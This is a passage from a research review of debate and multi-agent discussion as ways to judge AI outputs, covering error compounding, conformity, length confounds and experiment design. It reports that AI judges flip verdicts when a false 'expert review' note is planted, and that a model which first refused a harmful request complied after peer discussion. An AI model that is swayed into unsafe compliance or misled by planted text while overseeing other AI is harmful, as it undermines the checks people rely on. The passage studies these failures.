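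Lin and colleagues compared the judge's final labels with human labels, but they did not count false claims or missed points in any round either. Readers therefore cannot tell from a fall in the final score whether early mistakes led to later ones, the critic and defender began to repeat themselves, or the judge lost track of a longer transcript.

The average may also hide a larger effect in disputed cases. The system stopped a discussion early if the critic and defender named the same risk level or a new turn repeated an old one. The first round added $0.000163 to the average cost of a response, and the fourth added only $0.000023. A fourth round should cost at least as much as a first because there is more text to read, so perhaps one response in seven reached it. A net loss of 50 verdicts among those roughly 1,600 responses would be about three percentage points. Longer discussion may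 therefore have noticeably reduced accuracy in these cases, but attributing that to accumulation would require a record of the mistakes.

### Why the average model may stay where it started

Choi and colleagues found that a vote on the participants' first answers beat discussion on average, and that the gap widened with more rounds. They explain the result with a mathematical model in which each participant assigns a weight to every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total. After each round, the participant adds one to an answer's weight for every participant, itself included, that gave that answer.

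Suppose the right answer has weight 3 and a wrong one has weight 2, so each of five models is right with a chance of 0.6. On average three of the five will give the right answer, and the chance in the next round is then

(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.6.

In any one discussion the chance can move. If all five happen to be right it rises to 8/10, and if only one is, it falls to 4/10. Over many discussions these movements cancel out. For n models, a total weight S and a chance p of being right, the expected chance after a round is

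(pS + pn) / (S + n) = p.

Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. If the mathematical model is right, adding any number of rounds neither helps nor harms the average participant. The proof requires each participant's belief to equal the average belief of those whose answers it reads, which holds when identical AI models all read one another's answers.

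The theorem covers a single participant's expected accuracy. The group's majority vote can get worse even if that stays the same and mistakes don't build up. If five models answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. If discussion brings all five to the same answer and each is still right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time, because five identical votes carry no more information than one.

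The data fit the theorem only partly. Choi and colleagues call average accuracy "essentially flat" over five rounds, which is true on most test sets. But Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on formal logic fell in every round, from 49.4% after the first to 40.5% after the fifth. On arithmetic, copies of the same model averaged 81.4% when answering alone and 54.0% after one round of discussion.

The scoring method can produce swings of this size. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting scored 94.0% and two rounds of discussion scored 88.7%. With an older rule for extracting the final answer from each response, discussion scored higher, at 75.3% to 67.0%.

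The theorem also conflicts with earlier tests by Yang and colleagues. It predicts that when a lone model repeatedly revises its own answer, its final accuracy will depend on its initial accuracy. In the tests, final accuracy did not depend on initial accuracy, which fits the repair model. The martingale therefore seems to be the wrong description, at least for self-revision.

The weak point of the martingale model is probably its assumption that participants count answers and ignore the reasons given for them, so that arguments carry no information beyond who supports which answer. Judged debate assumes that good arguments persuade the judge more than bad ones. If they do, belief should drift towards the truth, and more rounds can help.

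Later work tries to create such a drift. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that if more confident answers are more likely to be right, giving them more weight raises participants' belief in the right answer on average. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets a similar result by training models to criticise what they read, though the gains shrink from round to round.

Choi and colleagues also tested an extreme case, in which a model had to keep the right answer once it had given it. After five rounds, the vote on formal logic was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% in the ordinary discussion. Models evidently reach right answers during a discussion and then abandon them. But the rule requires an answer key, and it inflates accuracy because even a model that was guessing would eventually pick the right option and have to keep it.

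### Agreement without independence

If discussion makes votes less independent, groups should become unanimous more often, including when they are wrong. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that after three rounds of discussion, groups had gained little accuracy but made more unanimous errors than models that had reflected alone. Over twelve rounds, the number of effectively independent voters fell. Accuracy can level off in this way even when a model in the group could have found the right answer.

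Xu and colleagues show how a right answer gets lost. Their groups had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, which spoke in turn for four rounds. When the two sides had disagreed beforehand and the group ended on one side's answer, it was the stronger model's answer about 80% of the time if that model spoke first, and 59% if it spoke last. The group's accuracy was 68.8% in the first case and 66.4% in the second. (This is the reverse of the late speaker's advantage with language-model judges.)

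In one example, the models had to say what determines the standard size of a key, the small metal part that locks a wheel to a shaft. Answering alone, the stronger model correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. In the group, both weaker models chose the thickness of the key, and the stronger one agreed at once without mentioning its own answer. All three kept the wrong answer to the end. When the researchers told the stronger model to challenge flaws and resist changing its mind, it defended the diameter, and the other two switched to that answer in the second round. Across ten pairings of models, this instruction raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 58.6% to 60.6%. Judged debates with assigned sides go further by not allowing debaters to give in at all.

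Models can also change their answers for reasons other than conformity. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) took questions on which five copies of GPT-4o disagreed and, as a control, asked each copy to reconsider without seeing the others' answers. Of 5,200 answers, 3,277 were stable, so more than a third could change without peer pressure. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), accuracy dropped after the first round for reasons the researchers could not explain. Of 648 models that had been right, 414 switched to an answer that no other model had given, and only two adopted another model's answer.

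Conformity can also improve a group's answers when the models with better answers persuade the others. In *RedDebate*, models often replaced an unsafe response with a safe one after reading another's refusal. But models were also swayed toward unsafe responses. In one discussion, the only one of three models to refuse a harmful request in the first round complied in the second.

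## Telling error compounding apart from other causes

Lin and colleagues attributed the drop in their safety-judging scores after three rounds to accumulating errors, but they did not count the errors. Error compounding occurs when debaters' mistakes at early steps cause wrong verdicts, and do so more often the deeper the debate goes. Testing for it requires measuring judge accuracy at each depth, how often debaters make mistakes, and how much a mistake lowers the chance of a correct verdict by the end of the debate.

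Let b be judge accuracy in debates where the debaters make no mistakes, q the share of debates with a mistake, and c the number of points that a mistake takes off accuracy. Then

accuracy = b − q × c.

Suppose that in one-round debates, judges are right 78% of the time when the debaters make no mistake (b), 10% of debates contain a mistake (q), and a mistake lowers accuracy by 20 points (c). Overall accuracy is then 76%. Suppose it falls to 72% in five-round debates. Compounding would explain the fall if q had risen to 30% while b and c stayed the same. But accuracy would also be 72% if q were still 10% and b had dropped to 74% because judges lose track of long transcripts. In that case, the debaters' mistakes would not have caused the fall.

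The judge's own mistakes therefore need to be counted separately. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a person who checks a single model's claims round by round. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out.

### Different causes, same curve

Suppose an experiment finds judge accuracies of 76%, 74% and 72% after one, three and five rounds. The no-repair model predicts an exponential curve, and 0.77 × 0.987^t for t rounds fits these figures almost perfectly. A straight line on which the extra reading in each round lowers accuracy by one point fits just as well. The repair model also comes within half a point of each figure if accuracy starts at 77% and each round has a 2.4% chance of turning a right position wrong and a 3.6% chance of turning a wrong one right.

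| Rounds | No repair | One point lost per round | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| 3 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 74.1 |
| 5 | 72.1 | 72.0 | 72.5 |
| 10 | 67.6 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| 20 | 59.3 | 57.0 | 64.9 |

Longer debates would eventually separate the repair model from the other two. But even at 20 rounds the first two columns differ by only 2.3 points, and telling them apart would take more than 3,500 debates of that length. That figure assumes both curves are known exactly, but researchers would have to estimate them from the same noisy data. It is better to change one possible cause at a time and see whether accuracy still falls.

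### Longer transcripts and extra material

More rounds usually give the judge more to read. If length itself is the problem, accuracy should fall even when the added text contains no mistakes or arguments. This is plausible for language-model judges. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises earlier work in which length alone lowered performance, even when the extra text was blank space.

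In *MADRAG* (2026), which used debate to grade essays, agreement with the reference scores dropped sharply when the researchers added a second round. They suggest that longer debates bring verbosity, drift and contradictions. Contradictions could be debaters' mistakes, but verbosity would make the debate harder for the judge to follow, so a drop caused by the extra reading could easily be mistaken for error compounding.

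Padding short debates to the length of long ones would separate the effect of length from the effect of what debaters say in the extra rounds. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) used this control on ordinary conversations, replacing a model's earlier replies with a neutral phrase repeated until the word count matched. In a debate experiment, judges would read a short debate, the same debate with padding, and a long debate. The difference in accuracy between the first two would measure the effect of length, and the difference between the last two would measure the effect of the added content.

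Added evidence can raise or lower accuracy. If it is the cause of a change, the accuracy curve keeps its shape when the debaters don't choose the evidence, as with the random pixels and shuffled cells in the image games. In a text debate, experimenters could control for added evidence by fixing the total number of quotations, for example at six, whether the debaters have one round or three. Extra tokens for a debater to think with are a separate possible cause, which the token-matched proposer in Arcadia Alignment's experiment controls for.

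Judges and debaters may also change their minds simply because someone asks them again. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) measured this in panels of models that checked answers and then discussed them. Most of the increase in agreement came in the first round. When panel members reconsidered without seeing what the others thought, they produced 79.6% of that first-round increase. Showing them only the others' verdicts raised the figure to 91.5%, so the arguments accounted for little of the increase.

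The direction of this effect depends on the model. *Who Convinced Whom?* compared discussion with the same number of rounds of private reflection, and Llama's accuracy fell when it reflected alone. So when accuracy falls over several rounds of discussion, the discussion may not be the cause. But in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), private self-correction was the only method that improved in every round. One model's accuracy on hard arithmetic problems fell from 27.7% to 18.3% between the first and second rounds of discussion, then recovered to 20.7%. Rethinking does not explain that loss, but the no-repair model does not predict the partial recovery either. The matching control for judged debate is to ask the judge for a second verdict on an unchanged transcript.

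### Changes in how the debaters play

If the last speaker has an advantage, accuracy will alternately rise and fall as single turns are added, because each turn changes which side speaks last. Debates of two and four turns will have similar accuracy, as will debates of one and three. Error compounding should instead lower accuracy with every added turn. Adding whole rounds in a fixed order keeps the same side last, and simultaneous closing statements remove the advantage.

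Spreading a fixed budget over more turns leaves less for each turn. In the trained-judge image games, for example, the longer game allowed six candidate moves per turn instead of 36. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) limited language models to 960 generated tokens per question under every method. A simple vote gave each of three answers 320 tokens. In the debate, each side had 192 tokens for its opening, 128 for its rebuttal and 64 for its closing statement, and a moderator had the remaining 192.

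More rounds under the same total limit would have shortened every speech, and shorter speeches may well contain more mistakes. The error rate per step would then rise because of the budget rather than earlier errors. In this study, though, debaters used about 85% of their rebuttal allowance and only about 15% of their closing allowance, so the limit rarely had any effect. To test whether smaller budgets per turn lower accuracy, researchers can run the longer debate twice, once with the short debate's total budget and once with its budget per turn. If the fall in accuracy disappears in the second version, the budget caused it.

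The wrong side may also become more persuasive in later rounds without the honest side making any mistakes. Accuracy would then fall even when everything the honest side says is true and relevant. To measure persuasiveness independently of the final verdicts, experimenters could show judges either the wrong side's first speech or its fifth, each paired with the same speech from the honest side. The persuasiveness scores in the QuALITY sweep were hard to compare between rounds because they lacked a fixed opposing speech.

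### Judges and questions

A judge who has only read short debates may handle long ones badly. If so, practice should reduce the loss of accuracy, even if the debaters keep making the same mistakes. Researchers could train judges on debates of every length and test them on new questions, or give human judges feedback after practice debates of each length. An easier check is to compare a weak judge with a better one, as the QuALITY sweep did, though the better judge may stay accurate only by correcting the debaters' mistakes.

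The effect of random errors also depends on the judge's starting accuracy. If each round reverses 5% of verdicts at random, a judge who is right 95% of the time loses 4.75 percentage points and gains 0.25, so accuracy drops to 90.5% after one round. A judge who is right half the time stays at 50%. The same rate of random reversals therefore looks harmful on easy questions but harmless on hard ones. A ceiling on accuracy can also hide a benefit of longer debates, as may have happened in the 2018 pixel game.

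Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tried to avoid both problems in their tests of AI agents by aiming for tasks that a model completes 25% to 75% of the time. They set the difficulty using a separate pool of tasks, which is an important detail. If experimenters instead keep the questions that judges happened to answer correctly after one round, some of those answers will have been lucky, and accuracy will fall on the next attempt whatever its length. (With two possible answers, guessing already gives 50%, so a suitable band for debate would start higher.)

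Debates with no fixed length tend to run longer on harder questions. The same problem affects judges that decide how long to investigate. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, November 2026) provides a large example. The experimenters gave four language models tools for checking whether an AI agent had completed its task, then added a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. They counted "harmful flips", in which a judge that had been right without the note was wrong with it. They also counted turns, which here are steps in the judge's own investigation, not contributions by a debater.

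| Judge | Correlation between turns and harmful flips | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.23 | 2,192 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.21 | 2,231 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.12 | 2,091 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.27 | 1,923 |

For the two Claude models, longer investigations went wrong more often. Brown and colleagues conclude in their discussion that telling such judges to look harder would not fix the problem. But they stress in the appendix that the number of turns was "observed, not controlled", and that nobody told the judges how many to take. The correlations therefore can't show what would happen if a judge took more turns on the same task.

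The correlations between longer investigations and harmful flips could have other causes. The runs come from five sets of tasks, and the share of harmful flips varied greatly between them, from 3% to 27% for Sonnet and from 12% to 77% for Qwen. If the sets with more harmful flips also need longer investigations, pooling the sets would produce a correlation even if extra turns had no effect. A judge already inclined to believe the note might also search longer for a reason to agree, in which case the inclination would cause the extra turns. The correlations are also weak, since one of 0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in flips.

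Each judge saw each task three times with the note, so the existing data would allow a fairer comparison between longer and shorter runs on the same task. Randomly assigning runs to last, say, five or twenty turns would be better still.

Results that go missing unevenly can bias a comparison even after random assignment. If hard cases drop out more often than easy ones, accuracy will appear to rise with depth. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, the number of usable cases dropped from 600 before the discussion to 323, 300 and 291 in the rounds that followed, because the program could not read some of the models' replies. Most of the failures came from one model, and the main pattern remained when the researchers removed it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used only questions with a valid result in every format, which at least keeps the comparison between formats fair.

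### How many debates a test needs

Even a well-controlled experiment can miss a moderate effect. Suppose accuracy is really 75% in short debates and 72% in long ones. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If each length has its own independent set of debates, the number needed per length is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

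where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the power. Here this gives

7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.2016) / 0.0009 ≈ 3,400,

or 6,800 debates in all. Halving the difference to 1.5 points would roughly quadruple the number.

Running both lengths on the same questions helps because most of the variation between questions cancels out. Only the verdicts that change now matter. If s is the share of questions on which the two verdicts differ in correctness, and D is the difference in accuracy, the number of questions needed is about

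n = 7.84 × (s − D²) / D².

| Share of verdicts that change | Questions needed to detect a 3-point fall |
|---|---|
| 6% | 515 |
| 10% | 865 |
| 20% | 1,735 |
| 39% | 3,390 |

In the first row, 4.5% of verdicts go from right to wrong and 1.5% go from wrong to right. In the last row, the two verdicts on a question are unrelated, so pairing brings no benefit. The actual share of verdicts that change depends on the experiment. When *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* removed rebuttals, between 1% and 6% of verdicts changed. New debates with new opening statements would probably change more verdicts. Judging the first round of a debate and then the whole debate should keep the share low, though debaters who expect five rounds may open differently from those who expect one.

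With few questions, a result of "no significant difference" is only weak evidence that debate length has no effect. An experiment with 400 independent debates at each length has a 16% chance of detecting a real three-point fall in accuracy, and one with 128 has an 8% chance. Using the same 400 questions at both lengths raises the chance to 48% if a tenth of the verdicts change. If judges were right in exactly 75% of 400 independent debates at each length, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy would still run from a six-point fall to a six-point rise.

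Showing that depth makes no difference takes no fewer debates than showing that it does. An experiment would need about 3,600 independent debates per length to have 80% power to show that judge accuracy differs by less than three percentage points between two lengths when the true accuracies are equal. Optimising the debaters can make the estimates noisier. Arcadia Alignment call their results on optimising the critic inconclusive, partly because stronger selection puts most of the weight on a few critiques. The settings where they expected the largest effects therefore also gave the noisiest estimates.

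### Planting errors in a model's history

The most direct way to measure the effect of a mistake is to insert one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using single models rather than debaters on a long but easy task. The model received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn (one exchange with the model), it received a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. Because the prompt contained the plan and all the necessary facts, any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

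If each step succeeds with probability p and nothing repairs a mistake, a model can complete about

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps before its chance of a perfect record drops to one half. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 138 at 99.5%. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best of those tested without reasoning beforehand, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns, which a constant error rate would explain only if it were at least 4.5% per turn.

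Sinha and colleagues scored each update separately, so a model that added the right number to a wrong total still got credit for that turn. This per-turn accuracy declined as the task went on. Wrong totals carried forward could not explain the decline, but the longer text could, and so could the earlier mistakes it contained.

To separate these two causes, the researchers wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy at the same length fell further as the share of wrong answers increased, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Length had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 after a correct history, but planted errors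 still lowered their accuracy.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing old turns from the context also helped the other models, but telling them to check their previous work did not reliably help. A debater can't fully ignore earlier turns or remove them, because a rebuttal has to engage with what has already been said. It is therefore unclear whether reasoning would protect debaters as well as it protected these models.

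Later experiments in more realistic settings found a smaller effect. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks. The agent succeeded in 40.1% of runs without failed actions, but in only 6.7% of runs where failed actions and their error messages filled at least 40% of the history. This 33-point gap reflects task difficulty as well as the effect of errors, because hard tasks produce more errors and more failures.

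The researchers then froze runs partway through and inserted either failed actions or neutral text with the same number of tokens, without changing the state of the game or the number of actions left. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points.

| Point of insertion | Turns inserted | Failed actions | Neutral text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way | 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.8 |
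| | 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −1.9 |
| | 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −2.6 |
| Halfway | 1 | −4.3 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| | 2 | −6.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| | 3 | −8.8 | −5.9 | −2.9 |

The errors themselves caused a drop of 1.9 to 3.8 points, far less than the raw gap suggests. The total drop grew with the number of failed actions, but the drop from neutral text grew about as fast. After accounting for length, three errors were not clearly more harmful than one. Without the neutral condition for comparison, the results for failed actions would look like clear evidence of compounding.

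Repairing a history is harder to simulate than damaging one. Pakhomov and colleagues froze agents that had entered a wrong value in a grid and handed the task to another model. Adding a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised the share of the next few entries that the new model got right to 66%, compared with 51% after an uninformative note. But when the researchers rewrote the record to show the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one, the share dropped from 50% to 44%. (The note and the rewritten record also differed in who seemed to be speaking and where the value appeared.)

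The note resembles a rebuttal because it leaves the mistake visible and corrects it. If someone rewrote an early claim in a debate transcript but the later speeches still responded to the original version, the result would be more like the falsified record. Experimenters who want an error-free comparison should therefore correct the claim and have the debaters continue from there, instead of editing a finished transcript.

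### Designs that could isolate compounding in debate

Labelling every statement as true or false would show whether debaters' mistakes become more common with depth. The labels should also record missed flaws and bad choices of subclaim. They should identify who made each mistake, because an error by the side defending the wrong answer can help the judge. Labellers should not know the verdict, or they may look harder for mistakes in debates that the judge got wrong.

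Even careful labelling can make mistakes seem to accumulate when they don't. Suppose two debaters each make five claims per round, all of them true, and labellers wrongly mark 5% of claims as false. The labellers will find at least one "mistake" in about 40% of one-round debates and 92% of five-round debates. Researchers need to estimate the labelling error on claims already known to be true or false, and report mistakes per claim as well as per debate.

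Researchers also need to label debates that ended well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed agent runs back to the step where the error entered. In one collection of runs, a bad decision typically became apparent six steps later. But successful runs may contain similar errors that the agents later repaired. In 26 of the failed runs, a second, independent fault contributed to the failure alongside the first error.

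Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting an error at a chosen round or level. They replace a sound statement by the honest debater with a flawed one of the same length, or with a sound paraphrase as a control, and let both versions of the debate continue. By stopping after different numbers of further rounds, they can see whether the damage shrinks, persists or grows. The damage from a single planted error need not grow under the no-repair model, in which accuracy falls with depth because old errors persist while new ones occur.

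Labelling and planting together can therefore predict the whole curve. Suppose labelling shows that the honest debater makes a new mistake in 5% of rounds, and planting shows that each mistake lowers accuracy by 20 points. New mistakes then lower accuracy by about one point per round. If the damage persists, accuracy that starts at 77% falls to about 76%, 74% and 72% after one, three and five rounds, as in the invented experiment above. If each further round repairs half of the remaining damage, accuracy falls only to about 76%, 75.3% and 75.1%. In that case, an observed accuracy of 72% after five rounds would mean that about three points of the loss had some other cause.

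Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, made predictions of this kind for six ways of organising groups of models, including one form of debate. They measured how an error in each model's input changed its output, then chained these measurements to predict the change in the group's final output. The predictions ranked the measured effects by size well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for the best method that skipped the intermediate steps. However, they were predictions of changes in content, not of the chance of a wrong answer.

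In the same experiments, a factual error in one model's input lowered accuracy by an average of about two to four points, while the same error in the input shared by all the models lowered it by 16 to 27. In a judged debate, an opponent can't be expected to correct a misreading that both debaters share. An experiment that plants the flaw on only one side would miss this kind of error.

The experiments closest to a debate with a planted error also come from group discussions. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to one, two or all three of the models in a group and tracked their answers after each round. To control for length, they had single models read an equally long passage with no content, which typically lowered scores by at most six points. A relevant false passage lowered scores by 12 to 43 points.

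When one of the three models had read the false passage, discussion was never significantly better than having three models vote without discussion, and on moral questions it was seven to twelve points worse. When two or three had read it, discussion often helped, by up to 24 points when the group decided by vote. So the planted error spread in some groups and shrank in others. The misinformed model was no more persuasive in a given disagreement than any other dissenter, but it disagreed more often, so the others had more chances to adopt its answer.

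Varying the error rate and depth independently would test the central prediction of compounding, that extra rounds do more harm when debaters are less reliable. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) does this in a mathematical model. Two debaters hold opinions on several propositions, and each argument rules out some combinations of opinions. With three propositions there are eight combinations, one of which is true. The argument "p, therefore q" rules out the two in which p is true and q is false.

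In the model, if every argument is valid, the true combination always survives and longer debates bring the debaters closer to it. If some arguments can be invalid, one of them can rule out the true combination, and further arguments can then lead the debaters away from it. Less argumentative strategies then do better in long debates. But the model has no judge, and it assumes that nothing can restore a combination once an argument has ruled it out, which is much of what an experiment would have to show.

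The quantilised image games are closer to the full experiment because they varied both the quality of play and the number of turns in games with a judge. But their players foresaw their own mistakes perfectly, and a poor choice of evidence could not make a later statement false. The table lists these partial tests and what is still missing.

| Design | Debaters on opposing sides, with a separate judge | Nearest work elsewhere |
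|---|---|---|
| Label every step at several depths | Not yet done | Failed agent runs, in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* |
| Plant an error and vary what follows | Not yet done | Group discussions, by Becker and colleagues; single models, by Sinha and colleagues and Wang and colleagues |
| Cross error rate with depth | Image games with two or four turns; no debates in words | A mathematical model, by Handfield and colleagues |
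| Pad short debates to equal length | Not yet done | Conversations, in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* |

"Not yet done" means that no published study seems to have used the design, though an unpublished study may have. The gap is largest for recursive debates, where theory gives the strongest reason to expect compounding. An experimenter could plant one false subclaim at a known place in a debate tree, vary the number of levels above it, and record how often the honest debater reaches it. Testing obfuscated arguments would require another condition where the debater does not know which branch contains the flaw.

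A single experiment could combine several of these designs. Judges would read short padded debates and long ones, each with either a planted error or a harmless paraphrase. The experiment would test whether the error lowers judges' accuracy more in the long debates than in the short ones. Detecting a three-point difference between these effects would take about 6,500 independent debates in each of the four conditions, because a difference between two differences is noisier than a single difference. A ten-point difference would take about 590 per condition, and using the same questions throughout would reduce the number further. Experimenters can therefore keep the number of debates manageable by planting serious errors.
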